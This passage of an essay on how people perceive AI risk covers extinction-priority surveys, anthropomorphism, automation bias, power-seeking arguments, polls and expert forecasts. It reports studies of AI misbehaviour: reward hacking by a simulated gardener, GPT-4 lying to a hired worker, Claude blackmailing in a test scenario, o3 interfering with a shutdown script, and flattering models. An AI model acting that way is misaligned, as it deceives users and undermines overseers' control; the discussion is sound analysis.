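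Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society". The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. 71 per cent of the American and 64 per cent of the Chinese participants set this threshold above their own estimate of the probability of extinction, so by their own standard preventing it should not be the highest priority.

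Yet 62.7 per cent of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Since 71.4 per cent had implied the opposite, at least 34 per cent must have done both. It is easy to agree that something should come first when the statement doesn't mention what else would have to wait. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, they placed extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Extinction's average rank was between fifth and sixth, but individual rankings varied more for it than for any other issue.

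The third study, with 1,000 Americans, tried to make people notice how large extinction is. Half of them first said how likely a risk to a city of one million people would have to be to deserve top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. Answering the city question first reduced the median answer for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But the two groups' priorities did not differ significantly when participants divided limited resources between extinction prevention and five other issues. On a scale from −3 (favouring the other issues) to +3 (favouring extinction prevention), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

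Even 9.5 per cent is far higher than counting deaths would imply. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city. On that basis, someone who would give top priority to a 10 per cent risk to the city should do the same for a 1 in 80,000 risk of extinction.

### Teaching people to multiply

People may simply not know how to combine a probability with the size of a harm. In their fourth study, with 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues trained one group in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes. Participants learned to estimate an event's probability and the harm it would do, then multiply the two. One example was an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands, which was enough possible harm to justify paying for precautions. On three practice problems with feedback, 85 per cent got at least two right. The researchers then told the group to use the method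 on the remaining questions, which were about extinction.

The training had almost no effect on priorities. The average was −0.69 with training and −0.68 without, and the median required probability was 20 per cent compared with 22. But trained participants thought extinction much less likely, with a median estimate of 5 per cent instead of 12. As a result, the share whose required probability exceeded their estimate rose from 61 to 77 per cent, although the researchers had predicted it would fall.

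Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, that they may already have been reasoning roughly by expected value, or that their priorities may be fairly fixed. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, because people who set priorities by expected value should have given extinction less weight once they thought it less likely. The training may have had two opposite effects that cancelled out, making people take unlikely disasters more seriously while persuading them that extinction was less likely.

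The scale itself is a reason for caution. Without any intervention, people on average favoured preventing extinction in the third study (0.54) and the other issues in the fourth (−0.68), although the studies took place only two months apart and recruited Americans through the same website. Something about the samples or the order of the questions moved the average by more than a point, far more than either intervention did, and the researchers offer no explanation. If priorities can shift that much between similar surveys, it is too early to conclude that they are fixed.

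Fifteen minutes of training is also a weak test of education, so these results give little support to premise (4). They do suggest that explaining the arithmetic is not enough. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much people prioritize those now alive over future generations, or how much they thought any given intervention would reduce the risk.

### What expected value demands

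The last omission matters because expected value depends on how much an action changes the risk. Suppose a government can pay for either of two programmes. A health programme would certainly save one million lives. A safety programme would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. With eight billion people alive, the safety programme would save 8 million lives on average (0.001 × 8 billion), so it is eight times as good. The two would be equally good if the safety programme reduced the chance by one in 8,000.

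The result of this calculation does not depend on the starting figure of 5 per cent. A reduction from 50 per cent to 49.9 would be worth the same, and a 50 per cent risk that nobody could reduce would justify no spending. So asking how likely extinction must be to deserve top priority leaves out what someone using expected value most needs to know, which is how much the risk can be reduced. Someone who puts healthcare first because doctors know how to treat patients, while nobody is sure how to prevent extinction, could be applying the rule correctly.

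The answer is very different if the government also counts future people. If there will be 10^16 of them, the safety programme would save one million lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of extinction by only one in ten billion. Almost any measure that might help would then take priority over almost everything else governments do.

Many philosophers take this as a reason to doubt the benchmark. Some ethical theories treat extinction as bad only because of the suffering it would cause, and many people think that someone who is never born has lost nothing. The American public seems undecided. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. But the 8 million lives in the example all belong to people alive now, so excluding future people does not by itself justify ranking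 the health programme first. Anyone who ranks it first must doubt that the safety programme would reduce the risk by as much as 0.1 points, or give another reason, such as a special duty to those already ill.

Other critics accept the values but reject the rule for combining them with probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, which would stop a one-in-ten-billion chance of a huge benefit from overriding everything else. His proposal wouldn't justify neglecting extinction if its probability is 5 per cent, the median estimate among Americans in the first study. It could justify ignoring each measure that reduces the risk only slightly, but then a thousand useful measures might all go undone because each was too small to count alone.

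Caution about risk can make preventing extinction either more or less urgent. Coleman and colleagues mention a precautionary principle that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over avoiding lesser losses, which would make preventing extinction more urgent than expected value reasoning does. But someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might fear a long, miserable future more than extinction, and so care less about making the future long.

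A cognitive bias is a departure from a stated standard, and here reasonable people disagree about the standard. Inconsistency is better evidence of a mistake, because no plausible theory permits it. The Americans who agreed that preventing extinction should come first, and then said it should do so only if extinction were more likely than they thought it was, made a mistake whichever theory is right. Someone who consistently puts people who are poor or ill today ahead of people who may never exist disagrees with Parfit, but that alone does not make them biased.

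## Treating AI systems as if they were people

The surveys on extinction mostly did not specify a cause, but the cause affects how people respond. Nobody tries to work out what an asteroid or a warming climate wants, because neither has aims. But an AI system answers questions, makes plans and carries them out, so people interpret it with the abilities they use to understand one another. They easily fall into anthropomorphism, attributing human traits, feelings or motives to something that is not human. Nyholm added this problem to Persson and Savulescu's argument. It may be the best example of evolutionary mismatch that AI offers, because the ability to hold a conversation was, until recently, a reliable sign that something was a person.

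### How people perceive minds

Agency detection is the tendency to infer, from cues such as unprompted movement, that something is acting with an aim. Very simple cues can trigger it. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a silent film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people who chased or fought each other. Presumably none of the students thought the shapes were alive, so such cues can lead people to tell a story about motives even when they don't believe it.

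Mind perception means judging which mental capacities something has. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs (78 in total). The characters included a baby, a dog, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as which character was more able to feel pain, or one personal judgement, such as which the respondent liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

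Gray and colleagues found that people's ratings of characters on 18 mental capacities varied along two dimensions. Experience, which covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, accounted for 88 per cent of the variation, and agency, which covers self-control, planning, memory and thought, accounted for 8 per cent. People rated God high on agency and low on experience, and gave a robot some agency but little experience. When they chose which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they chose which would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 for agency and 0.85 for experience. Participants saw only photographs and short descriptions of the characters, so none of them had talked to the robot.

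An AI system needs agency to plan something harmful, but it doesn't need to feel anything. Most people seem to think that feeling matters too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel from one's own point of view. Fifty-nine per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. The median member of the public gave a 5 per cent chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 1 per cent. The averages were higher, at 16 and 12 per cent, because a minority thought it quite likely.

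These respondents may have assumed that a system that can feel would also be more capable. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no ability on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. Someone who shares the public's view and is sure that machines feel nothing will expect machines to be bad at such work, and may underestimate them.

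What people say about machines is also a poor guide to how they treat them. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. People were more complimentary when they answered on the same computer than on a different one, as if to spare its feelings.

### Warmth and trust

People seem to trust a chatbot because they think it is competent, rather than because they think it is conscious. In a 2025 study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming, 410 people rated the mental capacities of a language model and then made decisions that they could revise after seeing its advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more capacity for feeling followed it slightly less. Belief in machine consciousness is therefore not the main thing to worry about.

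An AI's pleasant manner is more of a problem. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 AI models approved of users' conduct about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran experiments on 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers as better.

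A person's warmth towards us is some evidence that they will look after our interests, but the same cue can mislead people about a language model. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five models to write more warmly and empathetically, and the models' error rates on tasks such as factual and medical questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Together with Cheng's experiments, this comes close to the standard that the craving for sugar meets, which requires an old cue, a new environment in which it no longer works, and a measurable loss.

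People can also become attached to a chatbot. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Attachment could make it harder to withdraw a system that turned out to be unsafe. When OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

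### Harm without malice

Nyholm holds that people overestimate machines in some ways and underestimate them in others. The research on mind perception suggests that people overestimate the goodwill and understanding of a system that talks well, and that they may underestimate the danger from one that has no body or face and shows no ill will.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) retells the case of a simulated gardener whose designers rewarded it for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, so that it saw none, and stopped watering them. Few people would call this sinister, but a system that monitored a power station could kill people by making the same kind of mistake. It would show none of the signs, such as an evasive look, by which people recognise someone who is hiding something.

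This half of Nyholm's claim has less evidence than the half about misplaced trust. It relies mainly on Gilbert's untested list of what alarms people and on the public's belief that machines with feelings are the dangerous ones.

### Whether fears of AI describe people

If people readily imagine human motives in machines, some fears of AI may be about motives the machines do not have. The Quillette essay discussed earlier traced the fear itself to an evolved wariness of strangers, while other sceptics focus on what people fear. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the science writer Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive and seizing resources reveal more about people than about language models.

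Gefter begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a worker online to solve the puzzle. When the worker became suspicious, GPT-4 said that it had poor eyesight. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading". The researchers who ran the test had suggested the hiring website to the model and operated the site for it. But GPT-4 did make up the lie, so the story exaggerates its initiative more than its ability to deceive.

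Polvinen (2026), in a post recommending the essay, notes that Gefter draws on Ezequiel Di Paolo and enactivism. Enactivists hold that minds grow out of what living things do to stay alive. An animal that stops looking for food will die, so things matter to it. A language model does not have to do anything to keep existing, so on this view it does not want anything.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that people expect anything with goals to want to live because, until recently, every goal-directed creature they knew had evolved by natural selection. Creatures that did not protect themselves rarely left descendants. But a chess program "wants" to win only within a game, and nobody has seen one resist being switched off, even one move before checkmate. The article adds that designers can give future systems equally limited goals, which apply only while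 the system is running and always give way to new instructions. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* similarly blames the confusion on using the word "goal" for both the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets of programs.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also objects to the assumption that AI would desire power. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He has also joked that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors. Human Progress repeats the joke but admits in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and will not let others tamper with their goals. The joke is therefore a good reply to the idea that intelligence brings a desire to conquer,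 but not to the idea that an intelligent system would resist being shut down.

The HAL essay concedes that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human control could evolve a real drive to survive, so it suggests banning AI that can copy itself. It also accepts that a system without human motives can imitate them. In one test, Anthropic's Claude played an email assistant at an invented company, discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and threatened to expose the affair. The essay says the set-up pointed so plainly to blackmail that a model trained on human writing was bound to continue the story that way.

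Anthropic's 2025 results complicate this explanation. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. If it were only continuing a story, recognising the story as invented should not have made it behave so much better. But it may have learned to behave the way testers prefer, which would not be evidence that it wants to survive.

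### Power as a means

The usual reply to the sceptics is that an AI system might pursue survival, money and influence even without human drives, because they are useful for almost any goal, however mundane. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums it up by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

The charge of projection misses some of its targets, because some forecasts of AI catastrophe don't assume that AI has human motives. Pinker (2026), who is sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe, begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which an AI system kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. The system kills people because they are in the way as it covers the land with factories and solar panels, not for dominance or revenge. Showing that machines lack an alpha male's psychology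 therefore doesn't make this scenario any less likely.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) considers an agent that always maximises expected value according to its own goals. It assumes that an observer who knows nothing about those goals should treat every outcome as equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Suppose that letting people switch the agent off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among nine others. There is then a 90 per cent chance that its favourite is among the nine and it would rather stay on.

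The prediction is weaker in other cases. If two plans each give the agent a choice between two outcomes, and the plans share no outcomes, the agent is equally likely to prefer either plan. An observer can predict its choice only by knowing what it wants. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that works for all goals can rank every set of options. He thinks the idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. Being able to bring about any outcome would serve an agent at least as well as any alternative, whatever its goal.

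But developers do not pick goals at random, and the sceptics can reply that sensible developers will choose limited ones. A chess program evaluates only positions on a board, so it has no reason to avoid being switched off. Tarsney's agent compares outcomes in the outside world, including those in which it no longer runs. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which kind of system companies will build. Companies have a strong commercial reason to build agents that can carry out long plans in the world.

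Limited goals may also be harder to instil than the HAL essay implies. In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and warned it that a script would soon shut down its computer. The model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that such interference disappeared if the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over finishing the task. This looks more like confusion about orders than a will to survive, as the sceptics would expect, though confusion can also lead a model to disable its off switch.

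Thorstad objects to a later step in the argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI system, but that doesn't mean the system would pursue it regardless of the consequences. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad thinks neither the tomato case nor the mathematical theorems show this. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

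Thorstad is right that usefulness alone does not establish the conclusion. But his comparison with the bank relies on human psychology. People hold back from robbing banks partly because they evolved to live with others, and a machine may lack that restraint just as it may lack human ambition. People also judge each other's character by evidence such as a thoughtful refusal. GPT-4o's refusal shows that it can tell what people consider wrong, but this is weaker evidence of what a model will do when it has a task to finish and the tools to do it.

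### Petrov and the habit of trusting machines

People also trust machines that have no conversational charm. In September 1983, a Soviet network of satellites and computers mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches and reported five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with so few, and ground radar showed nothing. He also knew that the system was new and did not entirely trust it.

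The rule derived earlier for alarms supports Petrov's caution. Retaliating against an imaginary attack would have started a nuclear war, while retaliating against a real one would not have saved the cities under attack. If a false alarm would do at least as much harm as a miss, retaliation is justified only when the probability that the attack is real is at least 50 per cent. Petrov was deciding only whether to pass on the warning, but his superiors would have had just minutes to check it.

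Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what the machine misses, even when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it caught the event 59 per cent of the time, while students with no aid caught the same events 97 per cent of the time. Students with the aid also often obeyed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be completely reliable.

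Experts also trust AI suggestions that are wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent.

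However, automation bias may have little to do with evolution. Checking takes effort, and skipping it can be sensible when an aid is nearly always right. People also sometimes trust machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. Overtrust is therefore most likely with systems that rarely fail in front of their users, who also get the least practice at catching failures.

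Nyholm's two remedies are to take more precautions in building machines and to make people better at dealing with them. Petrov's case supports the second. He had trained as an engineer and later said that his colleagues, professional soldiers taught to obey orders, would have reported an attack. But the radiologists also had years of training, and experience only partly protected them.

The drawback of changing the machines is that people like what misleads them. Cheng's participants preferred the flattering model, so a company that made its chatbot more candid might lose customers to one that didn't, unless the law required both to change. Some precautions avoid this problem because they don't change the product. A hospital could have radiologists record their own reading of each mammogram before seeing the computer's suggestion, so that there is at least a second opinion on file when the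 computer is wrong.

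## What the public and experts believe about AI risk

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 per cent of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, and only 11 per cent were not concerned at all. This suggests that evolved minds can register the danger from AI, since we would expect most people to be indifferent if they could not.

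Eighty-six per cent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. When offered four opinions about the pace of development, 30 per cent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent said they should slow down.

Other polls from that autumn had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though they would rather slow development than stop it. In a poll covered by Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. Worry has grown in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

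Wording and recruitment can change poll results a great deal. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an online poll, open to anyone who signed up, in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. In a random sample, 3 per cent agreed. Roser therefore compared five surveys that used random samples, and in all five more people were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

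These results rule out the strongest version of premise (3), in which people don't register AI risk at all. They are weaker evidence about how likely people think a disaster is, because someone can sensibly be "somewhat concerned" that AI could threaten human survival whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

### The warnings of September 2026

The Quinnipiac poll came soon after two unusual events. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the models' guardrails. Then, in early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this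 decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows the post with 24 million views.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, note that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, had issued their own warnings days earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. ABC News reports that he warned that, without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within a year, possibly within six months. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in public attention. The security experts in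 Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* disagreed with the tone of the warnings and argued that the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic.

The 73 per cent could therefore be partly a reaction to the news. But Americans were already gloomy about AI before September, as Pew's June survey shows. Quinnipiac found that 55 per cent of respondents in March and 53 per cent in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The fear of extinction may still have risen, since the warnings were about extinction.

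A defender of premise (3) could say that these events supplied the cues Gilbert's list requires. A break-in is abrupt and looks intentional, and careless companies are easy to blame. On this view, people were frightened by the cues and might have stayed calm about an equally dangerous but quieter problem. This is plausible, but it also counts against premise (4), because it means that news reports and researchers' public statements can supply the missing cues without any change to human nature.

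Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Gilbert's list predicts this order, because a human criminal plainly means harm. Respondents also had ordinary evidence for ranking misuse first. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers, very probably working for the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Because the question made people choose, many of the 52 per cent may be nearly as worried about autonomous agents.

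### Liberals and conservatives

If everyone shares the same alarm response, political differences in concern about AI are harder to explain. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives. People choose to join YouGov's panel, so the percentages may be inaccurate, but the change over time is more reliable because YouGov used the same kind of panel each time.

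AI became enormously more capable in those three years, and both groups lived through the same change. If people had an evolved response to signs of a powerful and unpredictable agent, both groups should have become more worried, but only one did. According to the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982, people fear the hazards that their way of life gives them reason to condemn. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) draws on this theory and describes worldviews as stable, so that people who worry about one kind of technology tend to worry about similar ones.

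A stable worldview cannot by itself explain a change of 19 points in three years. More likely, AI acquired a political meaning it did not have in 2023. Liberals may associate AI companies with billionaires and with a Republican administration they distrust, while conservatives may trust that administration to handle AI. The two groups also follow different news. Some of the change could come from people who changed their political label but kept their opinion of AI.

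The size of the divide between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The difference was modest in Pew's random sample, where 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Worry about AI is common in both parties, and they differ more in how strongly they feel it than in whether they feel it.

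None of this counts against premise (1). Persson and Savulescu think that evolution made people loyal to their own group, and someone who adopts the group's opinion of a danger is behaving much as one would expect if they are right. Doing so isn't foolish, because hardly anyone can check for themselves whether an AI system is safe, any more than a Tukano cook can test manioc for cyanide, and most people have to rely on others they trust. But the group may hold its opinion for reasons unconnected with the danger. Education might not help much. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that, among 1,540 Americans, those who knew the most science and were best with numbers were also the most divided over climate change.

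### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have another explanation of why AI worries people, based on the psychometric paradigm, a method of studying perceived risk that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced in 1978. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, then look for the features that go with high ratings of risk. In a 1987 summary, Slovic described two main clusters of features, dread and unfamiliarity. Dreaded hazards are those that people feel they cannot control and that could kill many at once. Unfamiliar hazards are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

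The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings instead largely followed the number of deaths a hazard caused each year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the American League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* describes AI as a typical new hazard that people feel unable to control, and both traits go with high perceived risk. The paradigm therefore predicts what the polls found. This seems to contradict Weber's account of climate risk, in which people stay calm about dangers they have not experienced. The two can be reconciled, because a questionnaire brings the danger to mind, and its unfamiliarity then makes it frightening. People with no experience of the danger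 may seldom think of it unprompted.

The fullest comparison of public and expert views comes from Germany. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, using 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of the statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

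| Average rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, all statements | 13 | 25 |
| Risk, all statements | 35 | 19 |
| Benefit, all statements | −5 | 15 |
| Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |
| Likelihood that humans can no longer control AI | 18 | −24 |
| Risk from self-driving cars | 36 | −11 |
| Risk from AI that knows everything about me | 61 | 74 |

The experts expected more from AI in general than the public did, but thought catastrophe far less likely. They did see more risk than the public in AI that knows everything about a person or that divides society. The public's ratings were bunched together, with most of the statements on the risky side, as might happen if a general unease about AI influenced all of them. People who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit, and this link was much stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among the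 experts (−0.30). A technology can be both useful and dangerous, so a strong link suggests an overall feeling about AI more than separate judgements of its risks and benefits.

An earlier paper, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), found that perceived risk and benefit together explained 96 per cent of the differences in how positively the German public rated statements about AI, while likelihood had no significant relation to the ratings. The question told respondents to assume that the development described had come true, so they were right to leave its likelihood out, and the result does not prove that people ignore probability.

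The risk ratings are also difficult to interpret. Both groups rated the personal risk from AI that destroys humanity (42 for the public and 31 for the experts) lower than the risk from AI that supervises their private lives (67 and 65). Being killed is surely worse than being watched, so people must have been mixing how bad an outcome would be with how likely it was. The experts' ratings are also a doubtful standard of comparison, because more than half of the experts described their own knowledge as basic or well-informed rather than expert. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so the experts' figure for the destruction of humanity comes from about 25 people.

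The German researchers did not ask about dread or unfamiliarity, so their results are consistent with Slovic's explanation but don't test it. Experts may see less risk because AI is familiar to them, but people who find AI frightening are also less likely to become experts.

The psychometric paradigm predicts that the public will worry more than experts about AI. That worry is excessive only if the experts are right, and AI experts have less evidence to go on than nuclear experts, who had decades of deaths and accidents to count when the public was often thought to worry too much about nuclear power. Some of the features that frighten people are also evidence of danger, because a technology that nobody can control really is riskier than one with a reliable off switch. Public alarm is still poor evidence of how large the risk is, because the theory implies that people would be about as worried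 if the true probability were a tenth of what it is, provided AI seemed just as strange and uncontrollable.

### What specialists and forecasters estimate

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The survey is dated, since the researchers answered before most of the systems that alarmed people in 2026 existed.

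The most informative result is how widely the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Among named experts, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero.

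Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models agreed more closely than people do, but their agreement adds little independent evidence because they learned from what people have written, including the published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

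Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. They fell roughly into two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off if necessary, while the other expects advanced systems to act as agents that may resist control. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have held both views, which are compatible because a risk can deserve concern even if people generally overstate it.

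The least worried experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. Knowing such arguments might make the least worried experts worry more, but they may be unfamiliar with them because people who find the subject silly do not read about it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, which may have strengthened the link between familiarity and worry. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages may not hold for the profession.

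In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, who have a good record of forecasting, estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. The AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. The gap between the two groups barely narrowed over months of argument.

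Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now been resolved, including whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent, and AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Kestin and Soares note that this was over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. Both groups did badly, but the specialists gave the outcome nearly four times the probability the superforecasters did. Specialists can also overestimate AI progress. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them.

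People who underestimated the speed of AI did not necessarily underestimate its danger. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 50 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and a 1 per cent chance that it would cause extinction if it did, for a total risk of 0.5 per cent. If the forecaster now thinks its arrival is certain, the total doubles to 1 per cent, which is not enough to close an eightfold gap. For the estimate to go much higher, the forecaster must also come to see the AI as more dangerous, perhaps because fast progress leaves less time to make it safe.

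### When nobody knows the right answer

Premise (3) is that people misjudge AI risk, but showing this requires a correct estimate to compare their judgements with. Accident records provide one for driving. There are no such records for extinction caused by AI, specialists' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the best forecasters have a poor record on AI. One can therefore cite Yampolskiy to argue that the public worries too little, or LeCun to argue that it worries too much.

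In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts or whether extinction would be bad. New facts about today's systems would therefore not easily settle the dispute. LeCun argues that people will find a defence against each new attack by AI, as they did against spam with the spam filter, and that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need complex software that never has an error, and nobody would get a second chance.

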